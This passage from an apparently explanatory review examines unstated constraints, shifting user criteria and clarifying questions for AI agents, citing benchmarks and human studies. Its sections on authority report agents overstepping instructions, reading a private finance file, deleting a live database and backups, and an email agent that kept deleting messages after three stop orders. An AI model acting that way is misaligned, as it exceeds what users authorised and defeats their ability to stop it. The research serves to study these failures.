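| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Users usually notice a missing goal because the work doesn't get done. Without the constraints, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished task broke a rule. A user who looked only at the finished report would have no reason to suspect this. Agents that were given the constraints (top row) kept to them almost every time.

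The 4.7% is a poor measure of common sense. In the scheduling task, the complete instructions forbid the agent to open certain protected files, and the tools that open them carry a warning that they expose private data. The version with missing constraints omits both the ban and the warning. It also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that "appears useful", which encourages it to open the forbidden files. Huang and colleagues still count opening them as a violation, though a conscientious human assistant would probably have opened them too. Because the agent is penalized for breaking a rule it was never told, the task does not properly test whether it can work out constraints such as keeping the receipts.

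### Wishes that an assistant has to be told

Constraints specific to one user need a different test. *π-Bench* (May 2026) simulates five users (a researcher, a marketer, a pharmacist, a law trainee and a financier), each of whom has 20 sessions with an AI assistant. Their opening requests leave out a total of 524 wishes, such as that files be named the way the user chose in an earlier session. For each wish, the assistant acts on it without being told, the assistant asks about it, or the user has to bring it up.

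GPT-5.4 scored highest of nine models, acting on or asking about 67.0% of the wishes and leaving the user to bring up the rest. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest, at 43.1%. The score counts asking and acting unprompted equally, so it doesn't show how much the models inferred without asking.

The quality of the finished work was a poor indicator of how much the user had to explain. Kimi K2.5 met 61.6% of the requirements for the final result, close to GPT-5.4's 65.6%. The gap between meeting these requirements and dealing with users' hidden wishes was widest in preparing legal matters for handover to a colleague, where models met 84.1% of the requirements on average but dealt with only 38.1% of the hidden wishes. They could draft the document but often left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work.

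These results may overstate how well the assistants performed, because the simulated user always mentioned a neglected wish while there was still time to act on it. A real user might notice the omission only after the document had gone to the client.

A user's past decisions and files contain some of the limits that the user leaves out of a new request, and access to them helped the assistants. Removing the earlier sessions from a group of related tasks lowered the share of wishes that three models addressed by an average of 9.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4's share fell from 78.5% to 64.9%. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points because the user still supplied whatever was missing.

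### Inferring constraints from a room

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues pointed out that people have usually been living or working in a place before a robot arrives, so its condition already reflects what they care about. If a vase is still intact in the middle of a room that people cross every day, they have probably been walking around it. An intact house of cards is stronger evidence that people care about it, because it takes effort to build and falls at a touch.

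Their method considers different hypotheses about what the person values. For each one, it works out how likely the room's present state would be:

P(state | values) = the sum of P(past | values) over every possible past that ends in this state.

Suppose a stack of receipts has stood on a busy desk for 30 days. If the owner doesn't care about it, there might be a 5% chance each day that someone clears it away or knocks it over, so it would survive the month with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. If the owner does care, the daily chance might be only 0.5%, and the stack would survive with probability 0.995³⁰, or about 0.86. A robot that started with even odds should now believe the owner cares with probability 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.21), or about 80%.

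The inference works only where people had a reason to disturb something and didn't. If the owner had been abroad all month, the stack would have survived whether or not the owner cared about it, so the robot should stay at 50%. In one of the tests by Shah and colleagues, which took place in small simulated worlds, the vase stood well away from the person's path, and the method learned almost nothing about whether the person cared about it. The method also needs an assumption about how long the person has been acting in the environment. A robot that wrongly assumed the owner had been at the desk all month would be too confident about the stack.

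Objects can also stay in place through neglect, like a dead plant that stands on a windowsill for a year because nobody cares enough to throw it out. A request to tidy a room is evidence that something about the room is wrong. A robot that treated the position of every object as a deliberate choice would never tidy anything, so it has to distinguish what the owner arranged from what piled up. Receipts in a neat clip look more important than crumpled ones behind the radiator, but the crumpled ones may be those the owner hasn't claimed yet. Some constraints leave no visible trace, such as a rule that only the owner may read the diary on the shelf.

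Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that software agents often go wrong when they guess from their surroundings. They took 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old copy of some code or restarting a service, and worded each in 32 ways without changing the right answer. When the request named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. That fell to 8.6% when the request used a phrase such as "the old one" that could refer to several things. The agents picked a plausible candidate and went ahead, even though the action might be irreversible. The study tested three models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might guess better.

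### Limits on authority

Another kind of tacit constraint concerns what the user has authorised the agent to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. Emily loses nothing she wanted to keep, but she had asked for suggestions and the agent made the decisions for her. Her complaint, unlike the one about the receipts, does not depend on a bad outcome.

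*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) states the distinction formally. Let P be the set of actions that the computer system allows an agent to take, and D the smaller set that the agent's instructions assign to it. An agent oversteps when it changes something through an action in P but not in D. Being technically able to delete Emily's mail did not give her agent permission to do so.

A list of what the robot may do, with everything else forbidden, is just as hard to complete as a list of what it must not do. Permission to tidy the study surely includes opening drawers, even if the owner doesn't say so. It may or may not include reading letters in order to file them.

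Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 reported cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The agent could complete each task without overstepping, but nothing prevented it from overstepping. They ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual set-ups ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. In one run, an agent asked to find a sales target in its own workspace searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file.

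Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what the user has authorised. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than those that didn't (14.0% against 21.6%), though this might be because more cautious agents both consult more and overstep less.

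Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped and deliberately put pressure on the agents to do it again, so agents may overstep less often in everyday tasks. But the researchers counted only the violations they had specified in advance for each task, so they may have missed others.

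In the maintenance jobs, agents acted on the wrong object or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the set-up. Ji and colleagues give a higher range in their abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, because they count only the runs in which the agent acted. The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents went ahead. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when the wording placed the job on a shared or live system. Agents exceeded the necessary scope most often in jobs that involved shared controls. A household robot would make the same kind of mistake if it silenced a buzzing lamp by cutting the power to the whole floor. The rate was 77.2% for jobs on infrastructure and monitoring, for example, compared with 16.0% for managing software releases.

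An agent can do serious damage when a user leaves a constraint unstated. According to reports that Ji and colleagues cite, an agent at the software company PocketOS was working on a test version of the company's system in 2026, but its instructions did not confine it to that version. It deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them.

### A constraint that the user had stated

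In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw much the same job as Emily's. According to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue told it to stop three times by phone, but it kept going, so Yue ran to the computer to stop it there.

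Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. A researcher quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) said that Yue had lost the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

Emily's agent had to infer that a request for suggestions did not authorise it to delete anything. Yue's agent had been told this explicitly, so better elicitation would not have helped. Yue explained that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep working. The agent lost the instruction during compaction.

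The software could prevent this by storing the user's constraints where compaction can't alter them, or by letting the agent read the inbox but not change it until the user approves. Read-only access would block changes even if the agent forgot the instruction.

Yue's explanation may also be incomplete. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central) reports that Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. Compaction could explain how the agent lost the first instruction, but not why it carried on after three new ones.

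## Criteria that people form or change while judging

Summer Yue knew what the agent must not do and said so in one sentence. Many users can't state a limit that clearly, even when they try. If the robot arranges Marta's books by colour and she tells it to undo that, she may have forgotten to mention a criterion for her shelves, had one she couldn't put into words, or formed one only when she saw the result.

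Different evidence would support each explanation. If Marta forgot the criterion, she should recognise it when she reads it on a list, and the way she kept her shelves before should fit it. If she had the criterion but no words for it, her choices between photographs of shelves should follow a consistent pattern that her stated rule doesn't predict. If she had no criterion, her earlier choices should show no pattern, and her answer now may depend on which shelves she saw first or how the robot worded the question. None of these tests is conclusive, because a list can just as easily give someone a new criterion as remind them of an old one, and a person who has just made up a rule may follow it consistently from then on.

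### What people leave off their own lists

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how fully people can list what they want from an important decision. In three studies, business students wrote down every objective they considered relevant. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. Any ticked objective without a match counted as one they had left out.

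The first study asked students about choosing a business school, which they had all recently done, and had them rank their ten most important objectives straight away. The second did the same with other students but collected the rankings a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had come up with themselves. The third study asked students who were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people.

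| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already written | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, ranked at once | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three of Bond and colleagues' studies, people omitted slightly over half of their objectives on average, though the abstract gives the figure as nearly half. In the second study, 35% of students had left out the objective they later ranked first. In the third, students rated the omitted objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance on average, against 7.4 for the ones they had written. The true share omitted may be even larger, because students were generous about what counted as a match. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

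Forgetting explains these results well, particularly where the students had already made the decision. But the master list may also have persuaded them that some objectives mattered. In the third study, Bond and colleagues asked everyone to rate improving their communication skills, an objective that only five students had ticked, and it still averaged 4.7. People apparently give some weight to any sensible objective once they read it. An implausible one, mentoring other employees, averaged 2.9, so the students weren't agreeing to everything. The studies didn't test whether the omitted objectives had influenced which school the students chose, which would have been a stronger test.

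These students had a blank page, and some had a week. People usually spend a few seconds on a request to an AI system, so they probably leave out at least as much as the students did.

### Criteria drift

People also revise their criteria while they judge results. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine professionals who had experience building products on language models. A model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each one. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of automatic checks for the model's answers. The researchers' software, EvalGen, suggested criteria that participants could edit, then asked them to grade answers as good or bad so that it could choose checks that matched their grades.

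Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by requiring that everything the model picked out be a proper noun. After seeing how often the answers failed this requirement, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote just "Nike". This participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

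Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but can find those criteria only by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing any outputs. They also doubt that more time would help, because the participants' criteria had adapted to one particular model's outputs, and a new model would produce different ones.

This circularity is a smaller problem than it sounds, because people can start with a rough criterion, grade a few answers and then improve it. Participants did this, and several went back to change their earlier grades. The examples also have different explanations. Someone who objects to a hashtag on first seeing one may only have forgotten to mention hashtags earlier. The participant who couldn't decide about "Nike" probably had no view beforehand. The two who relaxed the rule about proper nouns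 had a clear criterion and lowered the standard to suit the model. The study had only nine participants, and most of them judged a task the researchers had chosen, so they had little reason to hold firm views about it. Criteria might drift less when people judge work they have wanted done for months.

Changes in people's criteria can also be hard to detect. One participant twice marked an answer as bad, despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A system that relied on those grades would have missed the change in the participant's opinion.

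Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for drift among people with more at stake in the subject. Five dietitians and five maths teachers wrote criteria for answers to questions in their fields, such as what someone with Crohn's disease should eat. Ten people who had used services like theirs did the same. They all first did this after reading only the question, then read three models' answers and revised or added to their criteria. The second round produced about as many criteria as the first.

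The dietitians largely drew on their professional knowledge from the start, setting limits on sugar and minimum amounts of protein before they saw any answers. The criteria they added afterwards were often about presentation. None of them had initially written a criterion about whether the answer was easy to understand, but after reading the answers they wrote an average of 4.2 such criteria each. Some additions were corrections. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet after an answer recommended it, though the dietitian presumably already had that opinion.

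Other additions copied features of the answers being judged. One answer opened by saying whether the product was a good choice, and a dietitian then required every answer to do so. In this second round, the criteria of experts, clients and the language models that Szymanski and colleagues also tested became more alike, because all three groups drew on the same three answers. The researchers therefore ask whether they had observed drift or *overfitting*, a term from machine learning for fitting a rule too closely to the examples at hand. Their design can't settle this because nobody saw a different set of answers or did a second round without answers, so some of the additions may have come simply from having more time.

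### Asking the same person twice

People can change their answers without changing their criteria. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two sessions whether each of 540 things belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. On in-between cases such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often reversed their own earlier answers, though nothing in the experiment had given them a reason to change their minds.

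In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed the data and found that the chance of a "yes" depended mostly on how typical the item was of its category. So the students had something like a standard, but their answers varied for items close to it. Marta's answers about a borderline room may vary from day to day in the same way, so a changed answer doesn't show that she has become more relaxed.

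Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how large this wobble can be among experts. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10, and without telling them included one of the ideas again in a second survey, typically about three weeks later. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift at all. Individual ratings moved much more. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points. Two ratings by one person therefore have to differ by more than

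1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On a scale of 0 to 10, a researcher could go from 3 to 7 without having changed their mind. Averaging helps if the errors are independent. A robot that had Marta rate four similar rooms each time could detect a change of about 2.2 points.

These results show unreliable ratings more clearly than they show the drift in judgement described in the title. The researchers also rated each idea on eight criteria, including originality and clarity, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight each criterion carried. This is some evidence that what people care about is steadier than the scores they give. However, the analysis estimated the weights for the whole group, so it could have missed individuals changing in opposite directions.

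### When clear cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to shift people's judgements in one direction, whereas random variation goes both ways. In the first study, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mixture didn't make this shift.

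The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common. It also appeared with more complex concepts. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected ambiguous proposals that they would have accepted before.

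A parent who trains a camera system to detect mischief by labeling clips from the playroom could go through the same change. Suppose that in the first month the children draw on the walls and feed peas to the dog. By the third month they have mostly stopped, and the parent starts labeling sofa cushions on the floor as mischief, which the parent had not done before. The system learns the wider meaning and sends about as many alerts as before, so the parent may conclude that the children are no better behaved.

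The system could cause the change through its choice of clips. If it handles obvious mischief itself and shows the parent only the rest, obvious mischief will seem rare and the parent's concept of mischief may widen. If it shows only suspicious clips, mischief will seem common and the concept may narrow.

Nobody seems to have tested this on parents, and rarity doesn't always widen a concept. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people who search for rare targets usually become less willing to report one, and that telling them after each answer whether they were right can reverse the effect. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices reading X-rays became more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when fractures were common. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found the same widening as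 Levari and colleagues, but the effect was small. Widening seems the likelier result for parents, because they resemble the novices more than the experts in that nobody can tell them whether an answer was correct.

Changing a standard as examples become rarer can be reasonable. Levari and colleagues note that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist shouldn't start seeing tumours in healthy tissue because tumours have become rare. Similarly, a parent's standard should shift if the aim is to correct whatever the children currently do worst, but stay fixed if the aim is to know about anything dangerous.

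Users' standards for AI systems seem to have moved in a similar way. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can prefer either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The study used only models that had stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose even when the same voter judged the same pair again. Voters became harder to satisfy but kept ranking the models in the same order. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

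Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, although the models had improved greatly. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so judging answers on the site can't be the only thing that made people harsher. Chen and colleagues suspect that better AI elsewhere had raised expectations. They controlled for recorded features such as language and difficulty but couldn't read the prompts, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the data didn't capture. The votes also can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

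### Whether there is a preference to find

Some psychologists go further and conclude from changeable judgements that people often build their preferences while someone is eliciting them. Slovic (1995) reviews the evidence in *The construction of preference*. The main evidence is *preference reversals*, in which two equally reasonable ways of asking produce opposite answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic give choosing and pricing as examples of two such methods in a later collection of papers, also called *The Construction of Preference*. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of £10 and another a 10% chance of £90. Both are worth £9 on average. A typical reversal is to choose the first bet but ask for more money to give up the second.

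As an argument about elicitation, it goes like this:

1. If a person already ranks one option above another, every fair way of asking should reveal the same ranking.
2. Fair ways of asking often reveal opposite rankings.
3. In those cases, the person had no settled ranking, and the way of asking helped to create the answer.
4. A system can be faithful only to a preference that existed before it asked.
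5. In those cases, there is nothing for it to be faithful to.

A question can create a criterion the user didn't have. Faltings, Pu and Zhang, in *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, describe a traveller who needs to arrive by 15:00. The booking system asks for a departure time instead. The traveller assumes the journey takes five hours with a change of plane, and answers 10:00. A new direct flight leaves at 12:30 and arrives at 14:30, but the system won't find it because it now treats 10:00 as the traveller's preference.

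The same example shows why the third step doesn't always hold. The traveller had a settled preference about arriving, but the question hid it. People also learn facts from the options they are shown. Someone who sees that every flight costs over £400 may raise their budget without caring any less about money. In both cases the answer depends on how the person is asked, even though they wanted something definite all along.

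Many preferences are stable, which is the most common objection to the idea that people construct them. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students didn't change their answers about chairs, and voters on Chatbot Arena kept preferring the same models. Marta already knows that she wants to keep her letters. Slovic claims only that people *often* construct preferences, which is compatible with these examples. People are most likely to do so when they have to trade off things they have never compared, such as a clear desk and papers within reach.

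The fourth step is the weakest. Even if a client had no opinion about staircases before seeing the plans, an architect can serve them faithfully by giving accurate information, showing real alternatives and accepting their decision. A robot could do the same for Marta when she has no view about how her books should be arranged. It would fail her if it showed her only one arrangement, took her shrug for approval and recorded that she likes books sorted by colour.

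### Learning from results or being led by them

When people change their criteria after seeing results, they may have learned something about what they want, or they may have been swayed by the results they happened to see. Either could explain why the dietitian demanded a verdict at the top of every answer. Perhaps opening with the verdict is better and the dietitian hadn't thought of it before, or perhaps the dietitian would have required any tidy layout they happened to see.

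An experiment could test whether people are learning or being led by the results they see. Researchers would randomly give people different sets of results for the same task, let them revise their criteria, and have everyone judge a fresh set a few weeks later. If people were learning, the groups' criteria should grow more alike as they saw more results, and people should still endorse their new criteria after the delay. If the results were leading them, each group should keep favouring the features of its own set, or drop the new criteria once those results were out of sight. Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Szymanski and colleagues did this, so their studies show that criteria change but not how often the change is an improvement.

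The difference matters most when people judge results that a system produced. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns had been grading a model that kept breaking it. If a developer had then scored the model by the relaxed rule, its score would have risen even though its answers had not improved.

### The first judgement or the last

If Marta had only forgotten a criterion, the robot should follow her later judgement, because it includes everything she considered earlier as well as the criterion she forgot. If she learned the criterion from seeing results, the robot should also follow the later judgement, and ask her again about rooms she judged before she learned it. If she can recognise a good shelf but can't describe one, the robot should trust her choices over her stated rule, and use all of them rather than just the latest. If her answers vary for no particular reason,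 the robot should give no special weight to the first or the last, and can pick whichever action is easier to undo.

On the constructed view, neither Marta's first judgement nor her last has special authority because of its order, since she may have made up either one while judging. A judgement's authority depends more on how she reached it, including whether she saw real alternatives, and on whether she still agrees with it the next day.

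A person's earlier judgement deserves more weight than their later one when poor results may have worn them down. If someone asks for every quotation in a report to be checked but accepts unchecked ones after the tenth draft, they may be tired. The system should point out the difference and ask which standard applies, because if it treated the acceptance as a new instruction, it would be rewarded for its own poor work.

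Chen and colleagues suggest reporting both a fixed standard and a current one, because users' needs may really have grown. A camera system could do this by keeping a few clips from the first month and occasionally asking the parent to judge them again. If the parent now marks as mischief a clip that didn't count then, the parent's standard has probably changed, and the system can point this out before reporting that the children's behaviour hasn't improved. Safety constraints need more caution. A parent who asked in January for an alert whenever a child touches the cooker may, after six uneventful months, dismiss one without looking. The system should keep sending these alerts until the parent tells it to stop.

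## Asking the user questions

The camera system could ask the parent whether alerts about the cooker are still useful instead of waiting to be told. One question could also have saved Marta's receipts, and an agent told to "clear out my old email" could have asked whether to delete or archive it. But a system that asked about everything it didn't know would never start work, so it needs a way to decide which questions are worth the user's time.

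### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists judge a question by its *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before acting, compared with acting on what is already known. For a question with possible answers *o*, it is

value of asking = Σ P(*o*) × max E[U(*a*) | *o*] − max E[U(*a*)].

Here *a* is an action open to the agent, U(*a*) is the action's value to the user, and each "max" picks the action with the highest expected value. The first term is the expected value of the best action given each possible answer, averaged according to how likely each answer is. The second term is the expected value of the best action the agent can choose without asking.

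In the email case, the agent thought it 60% likely that the user meant deletion, and its best action without asking was to archive, worth 7.6. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it can do what the user meant, which is worth 10 either way. The question is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 − 7.6 = 2.4,

and the agent should ask if the interruption costs the user less than that.

Suppose the mail program has no archive, so the agent can only delete the messages or leave them alone, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Without an answer, it should do nothing, since deletion has an expected value of −34. With an answer, it can delete the messages if the user wants that and otherwise do nothing, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 0 = 6. The request is as clear as before, but the question is two and a half times as valuable because the agent no longer has the archive as a safe option.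 A better safe option, such as a folder that empties itself after 30 days, raises the expected value of acting without asking to 8.2 and lowers the value of the question to 1.8. Developers can therefore reduce the need for questions by giving the agent an archive, a holding folder or an undo button, even if the model's grasp of language doesn't improve.

These figures assume that the user answers correctly. If a hurried user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the agent should be about 93% confident that a user who says "delete" means it. That is below the 96.5% it needs before deletion becomes the better choice, so it should archive the messages whatever the user says, and asking is useless. The error rate would have to fall to about 5% before asking was worthwhile. A question that is hard to answer carelessly, such as "Shall I permanently delete these 4,000 messages?", might reduce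 errors enough.

A question is also worthless, even if the answer is reliable, when the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. Which details are worth asking about depends on the purpose of the task. A request for a picture of a family at breakfast doesn't specify the food or the wood the table is made of, and the wood probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

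### Training a model to ask

The breakfast example comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), in which Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions about pictures. To reward useful questions, they needed to know what each request had left out, so they started with complete descriptions and removed parts of them.

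1. They took long, detailed descriptions of photographs, written by people. A language model split each description into at least 20 separate details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one, such as "Is the car red?"
2. They hid between 1 and 15 of the details, with important details more likely to go, and had a model turn the rest into a short, natural request.
3. The assistant saw only this request. It could ask one question for each hidden detail. Another model, with the full description, played the user and had instructions to answer only what the assistant asked.
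4. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and a third model applied the checks for the hidden details. The reward was the share that passed. If ten details were missing and the assistant's description contained six of them, it scored 0.6.
5. The assistant tried each request 32 times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average for that request. A detail that anyone could guess raised all 32 scores about equally, so the assistant gained little by guessing and more by finding out.

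On 78 pictures not used in training, the assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% after. When Pranav M R and colleagues did not let it ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from its questions.

When the assistant was free to decide how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too early and recovered less than when it had to ask one question per hidden detail. Training it with an "impatient" simulated user, who might stop answering at any point, didn't clearly help it ask the important questions first.

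A simulated user may be easier to question than a person, so Pranav M R and colleagues also tested the assistant with 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered questions one at a time until they chose to stop or reached 15. An image generator then made the picture. Each participant did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the original model. The trained assistant produced closer matches with fewer answers, averaging 2.81 per round compared with 4.90 for the original model.

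People gave the trained assistant fewer answers, but its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer, so the average exchange grew from 195 to 267 words. Rounds still took about a minute and a half less. The improvement in the pictures is harder to judge. The study measured it by converting each picture into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, on a scale where 1 means identical. The trained assistant's questions raised the similarity to the photograph by 0.016, and the original model's raised it by 0.0085. The difference is statistically significant, but the study didn't test whether participants liked the results better.

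Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and a question only had to remind them of something they had left out. Their first prompts were already long, with a median of 74 words, but still omitted enough for good questions to help. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether questions help people supply missing details, but it gives no evidence about criteria they haven't yet formed, since nobody had to decide what the picture should look like. Pranav M R and colleagues accept that real users' preferences may be uncertain or change as they go.

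### Questions that would change the plan

The reward in that experiment counted every hidden detail equally, but the value of information depends on what the agent would do with it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents can tell which details matter to the decision. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses to shifts. The agent gets a request and some records that are incomplete or out of date. An *operator*, played by a person or a language model, has the missing facts, for example that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40.

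Planning problems have the advantage that a program can work out the best plan and calculate how much each fact matters. Tang and colleagues gave each plan a loss of 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it fell short of the best possible plan. For a hidden fact *h*, they then calculated the *regret*:

regret(*h*) = min over plans of max(loss if *h* is false, loss if *h* is true).

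This regret is the loss that the safest plan can still suffer when the agent doesn't know whether *h* is true. Unlike the value of information, it is based on the worse of the two cases and needs no probabilities. Both measures are 0 when a single plan is best in both cases.

A fact can affect the outcome and still have zero regret if knowing it wouldn't change the agent's decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so an agent gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the recipe. The value of a fact can also depend on what else the agent knows. In the vehicle task, the early return time has a regret of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 if it knows everything else. The regret for a 25-minute limit on rides rises from 0 to 0.141 under the same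 conditions, so an agent that judged each question separately would never ask about the limit.

Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that change the plan with "twins", facts of the same kind that don't change it. For example, the early return of vehicle 1 changes the best plan, but an early return of vehicle 2 does not. An agent that understood its own plan should have asked about vehicle 1. The next table shows what four models had learned before submitting their first plan.

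| Model | Questions per task | Learned: facts that change the plan | Learned: twins | First plans that could not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. The margins of error overlap for all three, so their real preference for useful facts could be even weaker. That preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the irrelevant ones. Lack of planning skill explains little of the overall result, because only 5–28% of the models' plans were unworkable when they had every fact from the start.

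Operators answered only questions about specific things, because otherwise an agent could have asked "Is anything different today?" and learned all the facts at once. This rule made the facts harder to find than they would be in an office. A real dispatcher would answer that question, though probably not completely, since people forget to mention constraints in answers as well as in requests.

Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent could use the planning program to rank its questions. Before asking about a fact, the agent would plan both with and without that fact, and ask only if the two plans differed. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a similar approach for coding agents, which collects many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions per task, it balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than three other methods,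 on models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Similarly, a household robot could ask whether the owner has finished with a stack of paper only if it would throw the paper away after one answer and put it on the shelf after the other.

### Simulated users tell agents too much

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions with the same planning agent. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies said it was wrong without giving the fact that would have corrected it. A language model with ordinary instructions to play the operator left out that fact in only 7% of its replies.

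A benchmark that scores only the final plan would credit an agent with finding out what the user had volunteered. If a simulated user rejects a plan and adds that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, the agent can fix the plan without having asked anything useful. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet the rejections helped it cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Tang and colleagues therefore scored the first plan separately and built a simulated operator that copies people's habits, which withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time.

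Switching between simulated and human operators affected final scores less than expected. With the ordinary simulated operator, 6.1% of final plans were unworkable, compared with 7.6% with people. First plans failed more often with the simulated operator (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9%). The human operators were playing a role and had the facts on a screen, so real dispatchers might be more or less forthcoming.

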